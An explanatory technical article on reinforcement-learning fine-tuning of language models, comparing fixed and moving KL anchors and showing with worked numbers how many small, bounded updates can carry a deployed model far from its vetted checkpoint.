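# Fixed and moving anchors: how small, bounded updates add up to large changes in a model

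## What is an anchor, and what does a limit on each update promise?

In machine learning, an anchor is a reference model that a training method compares with the model being trained, so that it can penalise or limit the difference between them. The choice of anchor matters most for a model that keeps learning after its release. The developer has tested one version and then keeps adjusting it with data from its use. A training method can keep each adjustment small, but whether the total change stays small depends on whether the anchor is the tested version or a more recent one.

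### Policies, checkpoints and rewards

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The model produces an answer by drawing one token after another from these probabilities, which depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the action is a whole answer, so the policy π(y | x) is a distribution over answers y to a prompt x. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the action is a single token, whose probability depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. The two descriptions agree because the probability of an answer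 is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment. The vetted checkpoint is the one that was fully tested before deployment.

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for language models as a loop. The current policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, an assessment stage scores them, and a training stage changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores usually come from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they come from a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running unit tests on code.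 A developer can run the same loop after release, when prompts and scores may come from the model's users. The model's drift is its total change, in weights or in behaviour, since the vetted checkpoint.

### KL divergence

Most of these methods measure change in behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same answers it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

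With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model answers some prompt with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and an update changes this to 80% and 20%. The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.044 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.037 nats, so the direction of the comparison matters. A second update, to 70% and 30%, adds a step of 0.028 nats. The two steps sum to 0.073 nats, but the divergence of the final model from the original is 0.154 nats, more than twice as much. This couldn't happen with an ordinary distance, which is never greater between two points than the sum of the steps connecting them. Because KL divergence lacks this property, adding up the sizes of the steps can understate how far a model has moved.

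### Limits measured from the latest policy

There is a practical reason to keep updates small. The scores belong to answers that the present policy produced, and they give a good estimate of what a change will do only while the changed policy still behaves much the same. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, turned this into a method, TRPO, in which each update maximises an estimate L of the new policy's reward under a constraint:

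$$\max_{\pi}\; L_{\text{old}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]\le\delta$$

Here π_old is the policy that produced the latest samples, s is a situation, and δ is the largest average change that one update may make. Such a bound is called a step limit or trust region.

The theory behind TRPO guarantees that the expected reward never falls from one policy to the next in an idealised version with exact estimates and a penalty on the largest divergence in any situation. The working algorithm only approximates this. The proof's penalty would make the steps very small, so Schulman and colleagues replaced it with a constraint. They constrained the average divergence because bounding it in every situation was impractical.

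The theorem's guarantee concerns reward. If no policy is worse than its predecessor by that measure, the hundredth is no worse than the first. But the hundredth can still be far from the first, even if each policy is close to the one before it. The theorem also does not cover any behaviour that the reward leaves out.

A cheaper method, PPO, came from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It uses the ratio r between the new and the old probability of a sampled action, and the action's advantage A, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. The update maximises the average of

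$$\min\big(r\,A,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval by the nearest end of it. A typical ε is 0.2. If answer B in the example above scored well, raising its probability from 10% to 12% brings the ratio to 1.2, and any further rise adds nothing to that sample's term. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping or penalty averaged −0.39. After each iteration the new policy takes the place of π_old, and the ratios start again from 1.

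Clipping discourages large steps but does not strictly bound them. Once a sample's ratio leaves the interval on the side its advantage favours (above it for a good action, below it for a bad one), its term is flat and contributes no gradient. If the ratio leaves on the other side, the term stays active and pulls it back. Where the term is flat, other samples still change the shared weights, which can push the ratio further out. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found ratios above 4 on almost all of their benchmark tasks, although the intended ceiling was 1.2. Depending on the task, 25% to 45% of the cases met the gradient condition under which a small step pushes an already clipped ratio further out.

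They also proved that with three or more possible actions, the KL divergence measured from the old policy can grow without limit even when the sampled ratio stays in range. This happens because the probability of the sampled action can stay constant while that of another action falls towards zero. Their benchmarks were classic control tasks, but the argument also applies to language models. *EPIC* (2026), which is about language models, likewise treats clipping as a change of incentive rather than a hard constraint.

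A limit on the ratio only roughly limits how much a model's behaviour changes, even within one update. This is a particular problem for language models, because their vocabularies contain many very rare tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that whether clipping takes effect depends heavily on how probable the sampled token was. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, the ratio is 2, far outside the interval, though hardly any probability has moved. A fall from 90% to 80% gives a ratio of 0.89, which is not clipped, though a tenth of all the probability has moved to other tokens.

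### The anchor and its penalty

Many recipes for training language models also compare the policy with a model from further back. The objective that Tang and colleagues start from is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where r(x, y) is now the reward for an answer and π_ref is the anchor. The coefficient β, in the words of Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, "prices movement away from the reference distribution". The penalty discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, which is reliable only on answers like those it learned from.

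The best policy under this objective can be computed exactly by multiplying the anchor's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. In the running example, suppose the anchor gives B 10% of the time, and B earns a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0. The best policy then gives B 23% of the time with β = 1 and 86% of the time with β = 0.25. The penalty therefore sets how much reward is needed to offset each unit of divergence, and a small β or a large reward can move a model far from even a fixed anchor.

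In ordinary training, the anchor is an early model. Besta and colleagues describe it as a frozen snapshot, typically taken after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and before any reinforcement learning. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) names the original pretrained model as the typical choice. The vetted checkpoint comes later than either, because developers test the finished product. With a fixed anchor, this vetted checkpoint serves as π_ref for every update after deployment. A moving anchor changes over time, either because the developer replaces it with more recent versions of the model (re-anchoring) or because it gradually follows them.

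The terms for anchors and step limits overlap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and Zhao both call the anchor's KL penalty a trust region, the usual name for a step limit. The PPO paper has a variant with a KL penalty and a coefficient β, but Schulman and colleagues measured that penalty from the latest policy, so it is a soft step limit and involves no anchor. The names are therefore a poor guide to whether a method uses an anchor or a step limit, which depends on the model it measures from and when that model changes.

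### Both references in one objective

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, puts the two references side by side. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question q the old policy produces a group of G answers o₁ to o_G, and the update maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\;\underset{i\le G}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\underset{t\le |o_i|}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\Big\{\underbrace{\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\,\mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_{i,t}\big)}_{\text{reward, with step limit}}-\underbrace{\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]}_{\text{penalty for leaving the anchor}}\Big\}$$

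$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

The first mean is over the answers in the group, and the second is over the tokens in each answer. Here π_θ is the policy being trained, and |o_i| is the number of tokens in answer i. In the simplest version, the advantage Â is the difference between the answer's reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Unlike PPO, GRPO doesn't need a second trained network to estimate advantages.

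| | Step limit | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Measured from | π_old, the policy that produced the latest samples | π_ref, the anchor |
| Strength | ε | β |
| When the reference changes | with every new batch of samples | never, or whenever the developer re-anchors |

Computing the divergence over a whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so GRPO estimates it from the sampled tokens alone, as π_ref/π_θ − ln(π_ref/π_θ) − 1. For the first update in the two-answer example, the estimate is 0.193 when the sample is B and 0.007 when it is A. Weighting these by the new model's probabilities, 20% for B and 80% for A, gives an average of 0.044 nats, the same as before.

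A limit on each update may have little effect, as the settings in *DeepSeekMath* show. Its training run used β = 0.04 and made a single update after each round of sampling. At that point π_θ and π_old are the same model, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. Only the learning rate, one millionth, kept the steps small, and the KL penalty was the only term in the objective that discouraged the model from moving far from π_ref. The paper also describes an iterative version of GRPO that sets π_ref to the current policy each time it retrains the reward model, which moves the anchor and resets the penalty to zero.

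Other recipes remove the anchor altogether. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration, and *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) ignores it "for simplicity and memory saving", since an anchor requires storing another full set of weights. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. All three keep the clipping, so they limit each step but have no term that refers to the starting point. This may be a reasonable trade for a single run meant to improve mathematics, where the resulting model is tested afterwards.

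### Small steps and their sum

After deployment, updates come after the tests rather than before them. If the two-answer model again starts at 10% for B, and each update multiplies the probability of B by 1.2, the most that clipping rewards, then after nine updates the model gives B 52% of the time. Every ratio, for A as well as for B, lies between 0.8 and 1.2. No single update produces a divergence of more than 0.015 nats, but the final model's divergence from the starting model is 0.55 nats. A smaller ε would slow this change but not stop it, because each new limit is measured from the model that the last update produced.

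A KL penalty can stop this accumulation if its anchor stays fixed. With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for B, the best policy gives B 23% of the time, and further training with the same reward and anchor leads back to 23%. If the developer instead re-anchors to the result and trains again, the optimum moves to 45%, and after another re-anchoring to 69%. Each round looks as cautious as the one before, because the reward and β haven't changed. How quickly such rounds add up depends on the kind of anchor and on whether successive updates push in the same direction.

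Tests run on one checkpoint are evidence about a later version only to the extent that the later version still behaves like that checkpoint. A limit on each update does not ensure this, because after the first update the limit is measured from a model that nobody has run the full tests on.

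## How far can many small updates carry a model under each kind of anchor?

A limit on each update gives a limit on drift only if the sizes of the updates add up in a known way. The simplest measure with this property is total variation. For two distributions p and q over the same answers, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|$$

The total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of answers. If the total variation between two models is 0.05 on some prompt, the rates at which they show any behaviour on that prompt, such as refusing or inserting a bug into code, differ by at most 5 percentage points.

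Total variation, unlike KL divergence, obeys the triangle inequality, so the total variation between the vetted checkpoint π₀ and the model πₙ after n updates is at most the sum of the total variations of the individual updates. If each update moves the model by at most d, the total is at most nd, and it reaches nd when every update moves probability by the full d in the same direction. When answer B went from 10% to 20% and then to 30%, each step had a total variation of 0.1, and the total variation from start to finish was 0.2.

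Training methods usually limit KL divergence instead, but Pinsker's inequality converts a limit on one into a limit on the other:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) traces TRPO's guarantee that reward will rise to this inequality, with the latest policy as the reference. *OmniOPD* (2026), a method in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher, uses the same inequality with a fixed anchor, a frozen copy of the student's initial weights.

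The choice of reference matters a lot over many updates. A divergence of 0.001 nats caps the total variation at about 0.022. If the reference is a frozen copy of the starting policy, that cap holds after any number of updates. If the reference is the latest policy, the cap on total variation from the starting policy grows to about 0.022n after n updates. It passes 1 at the 45th update and then no longer limits how far the policy can move, because total variation can't exceed 1.

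### Linear and quadratic growth

That is the worst case. To see what happens in others, it helps to know how KL divergence behaves for small changes. If an update adds a small vector δ to the weights θ, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$$

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the probabilities of answers. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses this approximation to analyse anchors in language-model training. Because the right-hand side is a squared length, the square root of KL divergence behaves like a distance when changes are small. In the two-answer example, the steps were 0.044 and 0.028 nats. Their square roots add up to 0.379, and the square root of the total divergence, 0.154 nats, is 0.392. The match is imperfect because the steps are not tiny,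 but it is much closer than the match between the total divergence and the sum of the two steps' divergences.

Now suppose that n updates δ₁ to δₙ each have a divergence of e nats. As long as F stays roughly constant, the total is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_n)\approx\tfrac12\Big(\sum_i\delta_i\Big)^{\!\top}F\Big(\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=ne+\sum_{i<j}\delta_i^{\top}F\,\delta_j$$

The last sum runs over every pair of updates, and each term is positive if the two updates change behaviour in similar ways. If the directions are independent and none is favoured, the terms average to zero and the total is about ne. If all the updates are identical, each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs contributes 2e, and the total is n²e. Updates that undo one another can bring the total back to zero.

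Even a slight common direction matters when there are many updates, because the number of pairs grows so quickly. If the average cosine of the angle between two updates is only 0.01, then 1,000 updates produce about 11 times the divergence that independent ones would. (The cosine here is the one that F defines, so it compares changes in behaviour.)

The approximation fails far from the starting point because F changes. F stays constant for a normal distribution with variance 1 and a moving mean. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the general formula for normal distributions, which in this case reduces to m²/2, where m is the distance between the two means. A step of 0.001 nats moves the mean by √0.002, or about 0.045. The table gives the exact divergence from the start, calculated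 from m²/2.

| Updates of 0.001 nats | Independent directions, on average | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 nats | 0.001 nats |
| 10 | 0.01 nats | 0.1 nats |
| 100 | 0.1 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 nat | 1,000 nats |

Even the 1 nat from independent directions is a considerable change. It corresponds to moving the mean by 1.4 standard deviations, which gives a total variation of 0.52. At 1,000 nats, the two distributions have practically no overlap.

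Xiao and colleagues allowed the variances to change as well and asked how far apart two normal distributions can be if each is close to a third one between them. If the two steps have small divergences e₁ and e₂, the largest possible total is approximately

$$e_1+e_2+2\sqrt{e_1e_2}=\big(\sqrt{e_1}+\sqrt{e_2}\big)^2$$

Adding square roots predicts this result. Two steps of 0.001 nats can give at most about 0.0041 nats, slightly more than four times one step. The excess grows with step size, and two steps of 1 nat can give 8.1 nats. An earlier paper, *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021), proved a looser limit of about eight times one step for small equal steps. Xiao and colleagues report that researchers in safe reinforcement learning used this limit to extend a safety guarantee from one update to several. The new limit is about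 half as large for two such steps, but growth is still quadratic because two identical steps can quadruple the divergence.

A language model's probabilities can't move forever in one direction as the mean of a normal distribution can. In terms of behaviour, however, this means that small updates take effect sooner. In the two-answer model, about 21 updates of 0.001 nats that all favour B raise it from 10% to 50%. The same number of updates in random directions would typically leave B somewhere between 5% and 17%. (Both figures are calculations that add up the square roots along the path.)

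A fixed reference also makes the measurements comparable. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Drift-Constrained Optimization* that the matrix F changes at every step if each divergence is measured from the current weights. Measuring from one reference model gives every update the same origin and scale. Their method sets a maximum divergence from that model before training starts, which leaves only the direction of change to choose. In principle, such a limit could cover every update after deployment, provided the reference remains the vetted checkpoint.

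The size of a model's updates and its distance from the start can't be inferred from each other. In the training runs of *GrowMTP* (2026), the divergence from a fixed reference stayed below 0.007 nats per token, but the paper notes that this doesn't directly estimate the shift between consecutive policies, since a policy can move back and forth near its starting point. The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so 0.007 nats per token could amount to 3.5 nats over a 500-token answer.

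*GrowMTP* studies a draft head, a small attachment that guesses upcoming tokens to speed up generation. Because the method retrains the head after every update, the head's accuracy depends on the shift between consecutive policies, not on the accumulated drift. The same would be true of safety tests only if the developer repeated all of them after every update.

### Re-anchoring works like a weaker penalty

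The results so far concern limits on size and leave open which way the model moves. With a reward and a KL penalty, the outcome can be worked out exactly, since the best policy is the anchor reweighted by exp(r/β). After one round of training,

$$\pi_1(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the developer re-anchors to π₁ and trains on the same reward, the anchor already contains one factor of exp(r/β), and the new optimum contains two. After n rounds,

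$$\pi_n(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{n\,r(y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/n)}$$

A single round of training would produce this same policy if the anchor were fixed at π₀ and the penalty had strength β/n. Re-anchoring 20 times therefore has the same effect as dividing the penalty strength by 20.

Suppose the vetted checkpoint gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and a flaw in the reward makes r/β 0.5 higher for that answer than for the good one. Each round multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The table gives calculated values, with those for re-anchoring in the two columns on the right.

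| Rounds | Bad answer, fixed anchor | Bad answer, re-anchoring | KL of the latest update | KL from the vetted checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 11% | 0.011 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.6% | 60% | 0.031 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 1.6% | 95% | 0.007 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 1.6% | 99.6% | 0.0007 | 4.6 |

No update exceeds about 0.03 nats, and all 20 sum to 0.25 nats, about one-eighteenth of the final divergence. A developer who monitored only the size of each update would see it shrink in the second half of the run. The last update is smaller than the first because the bad answer's probability is already close to 1.

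When the reward changes between rounds, the exponents add:

$$\pi_n(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(y)+r_2(y)+\dots+r_n(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If one round favours an answer and the next disfavours it equally, the two updates cancel. A preference that recurs in every round grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n, while one that varies by chance grows more slowly.

This formula has been known in reinforcement learning for some time. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) analysed algorithms that penalise divergence from the previous policy at every iteration. These algorithms use q-values, which are estimates of the total reward that will follow an action. The paper showed that the penalty implicitly averages the q-values from all earlier iterations. The sum in the exponent is n times their average, so random errors in the estimates partly cancel, but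 averaging does not reduce an error that is the same every time.

Some later methods use the average deliberately. Politex, an algorithm that builds each policy from the q-values of all the previous ones, ordinarily has to store all or some of those q-values. The method in *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) tries to approximate their average directly. In this literature, accumulation is an advantage because it combines evidence from many noisy rounds. After deployment, it also helps the model learn what the developer wants it to learn, but it accumulates the effects of flaws in the reward just as efficiently.

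With a fixed anchor, the optimum after round n is π₀ reweighted by exp(rₙ/β), so it doesn't depend on earlier rewards. This prevents accumulation, but a skill taught in round 1 is lost at the round 2 optimum unless the round 2 reward also covers it. The developer could keep the anchor fixed and train on the sum of all rewards so far, but the exponents would then add up as they do under re-anchoring, and the model would drift just as far. Training on the average of the rewards keeps drift within the limit for one round, but gives each separate lesson only 1/n of its original weight.

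Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, object to fixed anchors on similar grounds. As training goes on, the best policy may lie far from the initial model, and a penalty that keeps the model close to the initial one then causes underfitting. They instead replace the anchor with the current policy every N steps. By the formula above, the exponent then grows less often, but it still grows. If N is 100 and each stage reaches its optimum, 1,000 steps include ten re-anchorings, which in the example is enough to take the bad answer from 1% to 60%.

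### The limit that a fixed anchor sets

With a fixed anchor there is a limit on drift that doesn't depend on the number of updates. The anchor is itself one of the policies that training could choose, and its penalty is zero. The optimum π* must do at least as well on the objective, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]$$

Rearranging gives

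$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\;\le\;\frac{R}{\beta}$$

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 2, the model ends within 0.5 nats of the vetted checkpoint, whether it has had one update or a thousand.

Re-anchoring replaces β with β/n, so the limit becomes nR/β. To keep total drift within K nats, a developer with a fixed anchor can set β to R/K once. A developer who re-anchors needs a β of nR/K for the same guarantee, and so must know the number of updates, n, in advance.

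The divergence of π* from π₀ is also at most R²/(8β²), a tighter limit when R/β is small, because the variance of a reward with range R can't exceed R²/4. In the example with the bad answer, R/β is 0.5, which gives 0.031 nats, the size of the largest update in the table. For n re-anchorings this limit grows with n², as it does for steps that all point the same way, because repeating the same reward pushes every update in the same direction.

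The guarantee for a fixed anchor depends on three assumptions. One is that training finds the policy that maximizes the objective, but the argument only needs a policy that scores at least as well on the objective as the anchor does. A developer can check this by estimating the average reward and the divergence for both. According to an identity in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), a policy's shortfall on the objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. A run that ends 0.1β below the best possible score is therefore 0.1 nats from the optimal policy.

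The scale of the reward must also stay the same. In GRPO it changes, because the method divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. If half the answers in a group are right, the difference between a right and a wrong answer grows from 1 to 2. If only one answer in a group of 64 is right, the difference grows to 8, so the same β allows four times as much divergence. Even with a stable scale, a β that is too small does little to limit divergence. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty on whole answers, the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath* would give a limit of 25 nats, enough for an answer with a probability of one in 70 billion to become almost certain.

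The remaining assumption is that the penalty is measured on the inputs that matter. The divergence is an average over prompts, usually the ones in the training data. An average of 0.1 nats could mean 10 nats on 1% of the prompts and none on the rest, and it doesn't limit the divergence on prompts outside the sample. Yuan and colleagues' method learns from task data and measures drift on a separate, general collection of prompts. *OmniOPD* applies the penalty to the tokens that its teacher doesn't check, where nothing else would restrain the student.

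Even when all three assumptions hold, a small divergence allows rare behaviour to become much more common. Suppose the vetted checkpoint does something harmful once in a million answers. A model within 0.1 nats of it could do the same thing 1.2% of the time, about 12,000 times as often. Pinsker's inequality doesn't rule this out, because at 0.1 nats it only limits the change in any probability to about 22 percentage points.

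The limit also depends on the order of the two models in the divergence. The 1.2% figure is for the usual penalty, the divergence of the trained model from the anchor. Yuan and colleagues and *OmniOPD* measure the divergence of the anchor from the trained model. In that order, 0.1 nats would allow the behaviour to rise to 9.5%, because the average is over what the anchor does, and the anchor almost never does the harmful thing. The usual order therefore limits rare behaviour more tightly, although *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* notes that either order preserves TRPO's guarantee of rising reward.

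A developer who knows the range of the reward, R, can put a tighter limit on rare behaviour than one who knows only the divergence. At the optimum of the penalised objective, no answer can become more probable by a factor of more than exp(R/β). If R/β is 0.1, the one-in-a-million behaviour rises by at most 11% of its original rate. To reach 1.2%, it would need a reward advantage of about 9.4β. A measured divergence of 0.1 nats can't rule out that increase, because a large advantage for a very rare answer adds little to the average divergence.

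### Where re-anchored updates stop

If the objective stays the same, the behaviour of a model trained with a moving anchor has a limit, which is the policy that training would choose with no penalty. Writers on moving anchors sometimes describe the drift as having no limit. Zheng and colleagues compare a penalty measured from the previous step to a limit on velocity. They are right that it doesn't restrict the total displacement from the initial weights, but their conclusion that it "allows unbounded drift" doesn't hold for the model's behaviour under a fixed objective.

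The formula for repeated re-anchoring already implies this. As n grows, the effective penalty β/n tends to zero. In this limit, as Zhao describes, the policy concentrates on the answers with the highest reward among those the reference can produce. In the example, the bad answer's probability approaches 100%, and the divergence from the vetted checkpoint approaches but never exceeds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. In this idealised calculation, answers with equal rewards keep the relative proportions they had in the vetted checkpoint, but shared weights in a real network can disturb those proportions.

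In optimisation theory this procedure is a proximal-point method. It solves a problem in stages, each penalising distance from the previous stage's solution. The penalty makes each stage easier or more stable, and its effect fades as the solutions converge. Mirror descent, a closely related method, replaces the objective at each step with a linear approximation. When the distance is KL divergence, its update multiplies the old probabilities by an exponential of the estimated reward, as this procedure does.

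Researchers in reinforcement learning rely on this property. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) trains simulated robots using a trust region around the previous iterate, and stresses that this constraint doesn't bias the final solution of the improvement step. Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, likewise note that a penalty on divergence from the previous policy vanishes once the iteration converges. In their setting, the final policy is deterministic and always takes the best action.

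The clearest comparison of the two kinds of anchor comes from game theory. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. When the equilibrium requires both players to randomise, a standard learning rule circles around it and keeps returning close to earlier strategies. A KL penalty with a fixed reference makes learning converge, but to a different point, because the penalty changes the game.

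Perolat and colleagues therefore solved the penalised game, made the solution the new reference, and repeated the process. They proved that the solutions converge to the equilibrium of the original game. If π* is that equilibrium and πₖ is the solution after k rounds, then, summing over both players,

$$\sum_{i}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*i}\|\pi^i_k)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*i}\|\pi^i_{k-1})\Big]\le-\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^i_k\|\pi^i_{k-1})$$

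Each round moves the strategies closer to the equilibrium by at least the size of the step. In this work, the pull towards the reference was an unwanted side effect, and re-anchoring was the way to remove it. But a developer who uses an anchor to keep a model close to its vetted checkpoint wants to keep that pull.

For a single model with a constant reward, a short calculation gives an exact version. Let π* now be the limit of the re-anchored policies, and write r(π) for a policy's average reward:

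$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_k)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{k-1})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k-1})-\frac{r(\pi^*)-r(\pi_k)}{\beta}$$

The divergence on the left can't fall below zero, and both terms subtracted on the right are zero or more. The steps over all rounds therefore add up to at most the original divergence D_KL(π*‖π₀), so they must shrink towards zero. The same reasoning limits the remaining gap in reward after n rounds to β D_KL(π*‖π₀)/n. With a larger β, the model still approaches π*, but more slowly.

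Zheng and colleagues were writing about displacement in weights, for which "unbounded" can be accurate. In the example, the log-odds of the bad answer rise by 0.5 in every round, even when its probability is already 99.9% and hardly changes. A network's weights might have to keep growing to produce these rising log-odds.

The limit on behaviour may not be reassuring either. The unpenalised optimum is the policy that scores best on the reward, even where the reward is wrong, and penalties are often used to avoid that policy. The result also requires the objective to stay constant. If users and tasks change, each update has a different optimum, and the model can keep moving as long as the rewards keep changing. The guaranteed limit is then nR/β, and how close the model gets to it depends on whether successive rewards favour the same answers.

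## How does a random walk differ from a directed one, and what does an anchor do to each?

How far repeated updates carry a model depends on how much they push in the same direction, and a one-dimensional process is enough to show the effect. Let x be the model's position on a line, with the vetted checkpoint at 0. Each update changes the position to

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k\,(x_t-a_t)+b+s\,\varepsilon_t$$

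Here a_t is the anchor's position, and k is the fraction of the distance to the anchor that the pull removes at each update. The bias b is constant. Each ε_t is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the noise has standard deviation s.

The pull toward the anchor represents a KL penalty. For small changes, one gradient step with learning rate η on a penalty of strength β removes a fraction k = ηβF of the distance to the anchor, where F is the Fisher information from the quadratic approximation to KL divergence.

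### How a small bias overtakes the noise

Without a pull, the position after n updates is nb plus the sum of n noise terms. The biases add up directly, while for independent noise it is the variances that add up, so

$$\mathbb{E}[x_n^2]=n^2b^2+n\,s^2$$

A directed walk produces the first term and a random walk produces the second. The two terms are equal when n = (s/b)², and the bias contributes more when n is larger.

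With a bias of 0.05 and a noise of 1 per update, about 52% of updates move the model in the direction of the bias and 48% move it the other way, so a single update is very weak evidence of the bias. The average offset catches up with the standard deviation after 400 updates, when both are 20. After 10,000 updates, the average offset is 500 and the standard deviation is only 100, so the model's position depends mostly on the bias.

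Measuring the bias takes longer than reaching the crossover. The average of n updates estimates the bias b with a standard error of s/√n, which is as large as b at 400 updates. The bias reaches two standard errors only after 1,600 updates, when the average offset is already 80. A developer who tracks only this quantity therefore can't confirm the bias statistically until it dominates the drift.

### What each anchor does

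A fixed anchor stays at 0. The average position stops changing when the pull on it, k times the offset, equals the bias, which happens at an offset of b/k. The variance V settles where the pull removes as much of it as each update adds, so V = (1 − k)²V + s², which gives

$$\text{average offset}=\frac{b}{k},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{k(2-k)}}$$

With k = 0.01, the model settles at an average offset of 5 with a standard deviation of about 7.

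If the developer instead resets the anchor to the latest model at every step, the distance to the anchor is zero whenever the pull applies, so the pull has no effect, however large k is. The table gives calculated values for both cases.

| Updates | Average offset, anchor reset every step | Standard deviation | Average offset, fixed anchor | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
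| 100 | 5 | 10 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 1,600 | 80 | 40 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 5.0 | 7.1 |

Anchors that follow the model with a delay fall between these extremes. A step limit would make little difference to either, because a cap of 4 on update size would affect only about one update in 15,000, and the model without a pull would still travel about 500.

The fixed anchor also matters when the updates have no bias. After 10,000 updates, a random walk without a pull has a standard deviation of 100, compared with 7.1 under the fixed anchor. So a model may have moved far from its vetted checkpoint even if its updates have no preferred direction.

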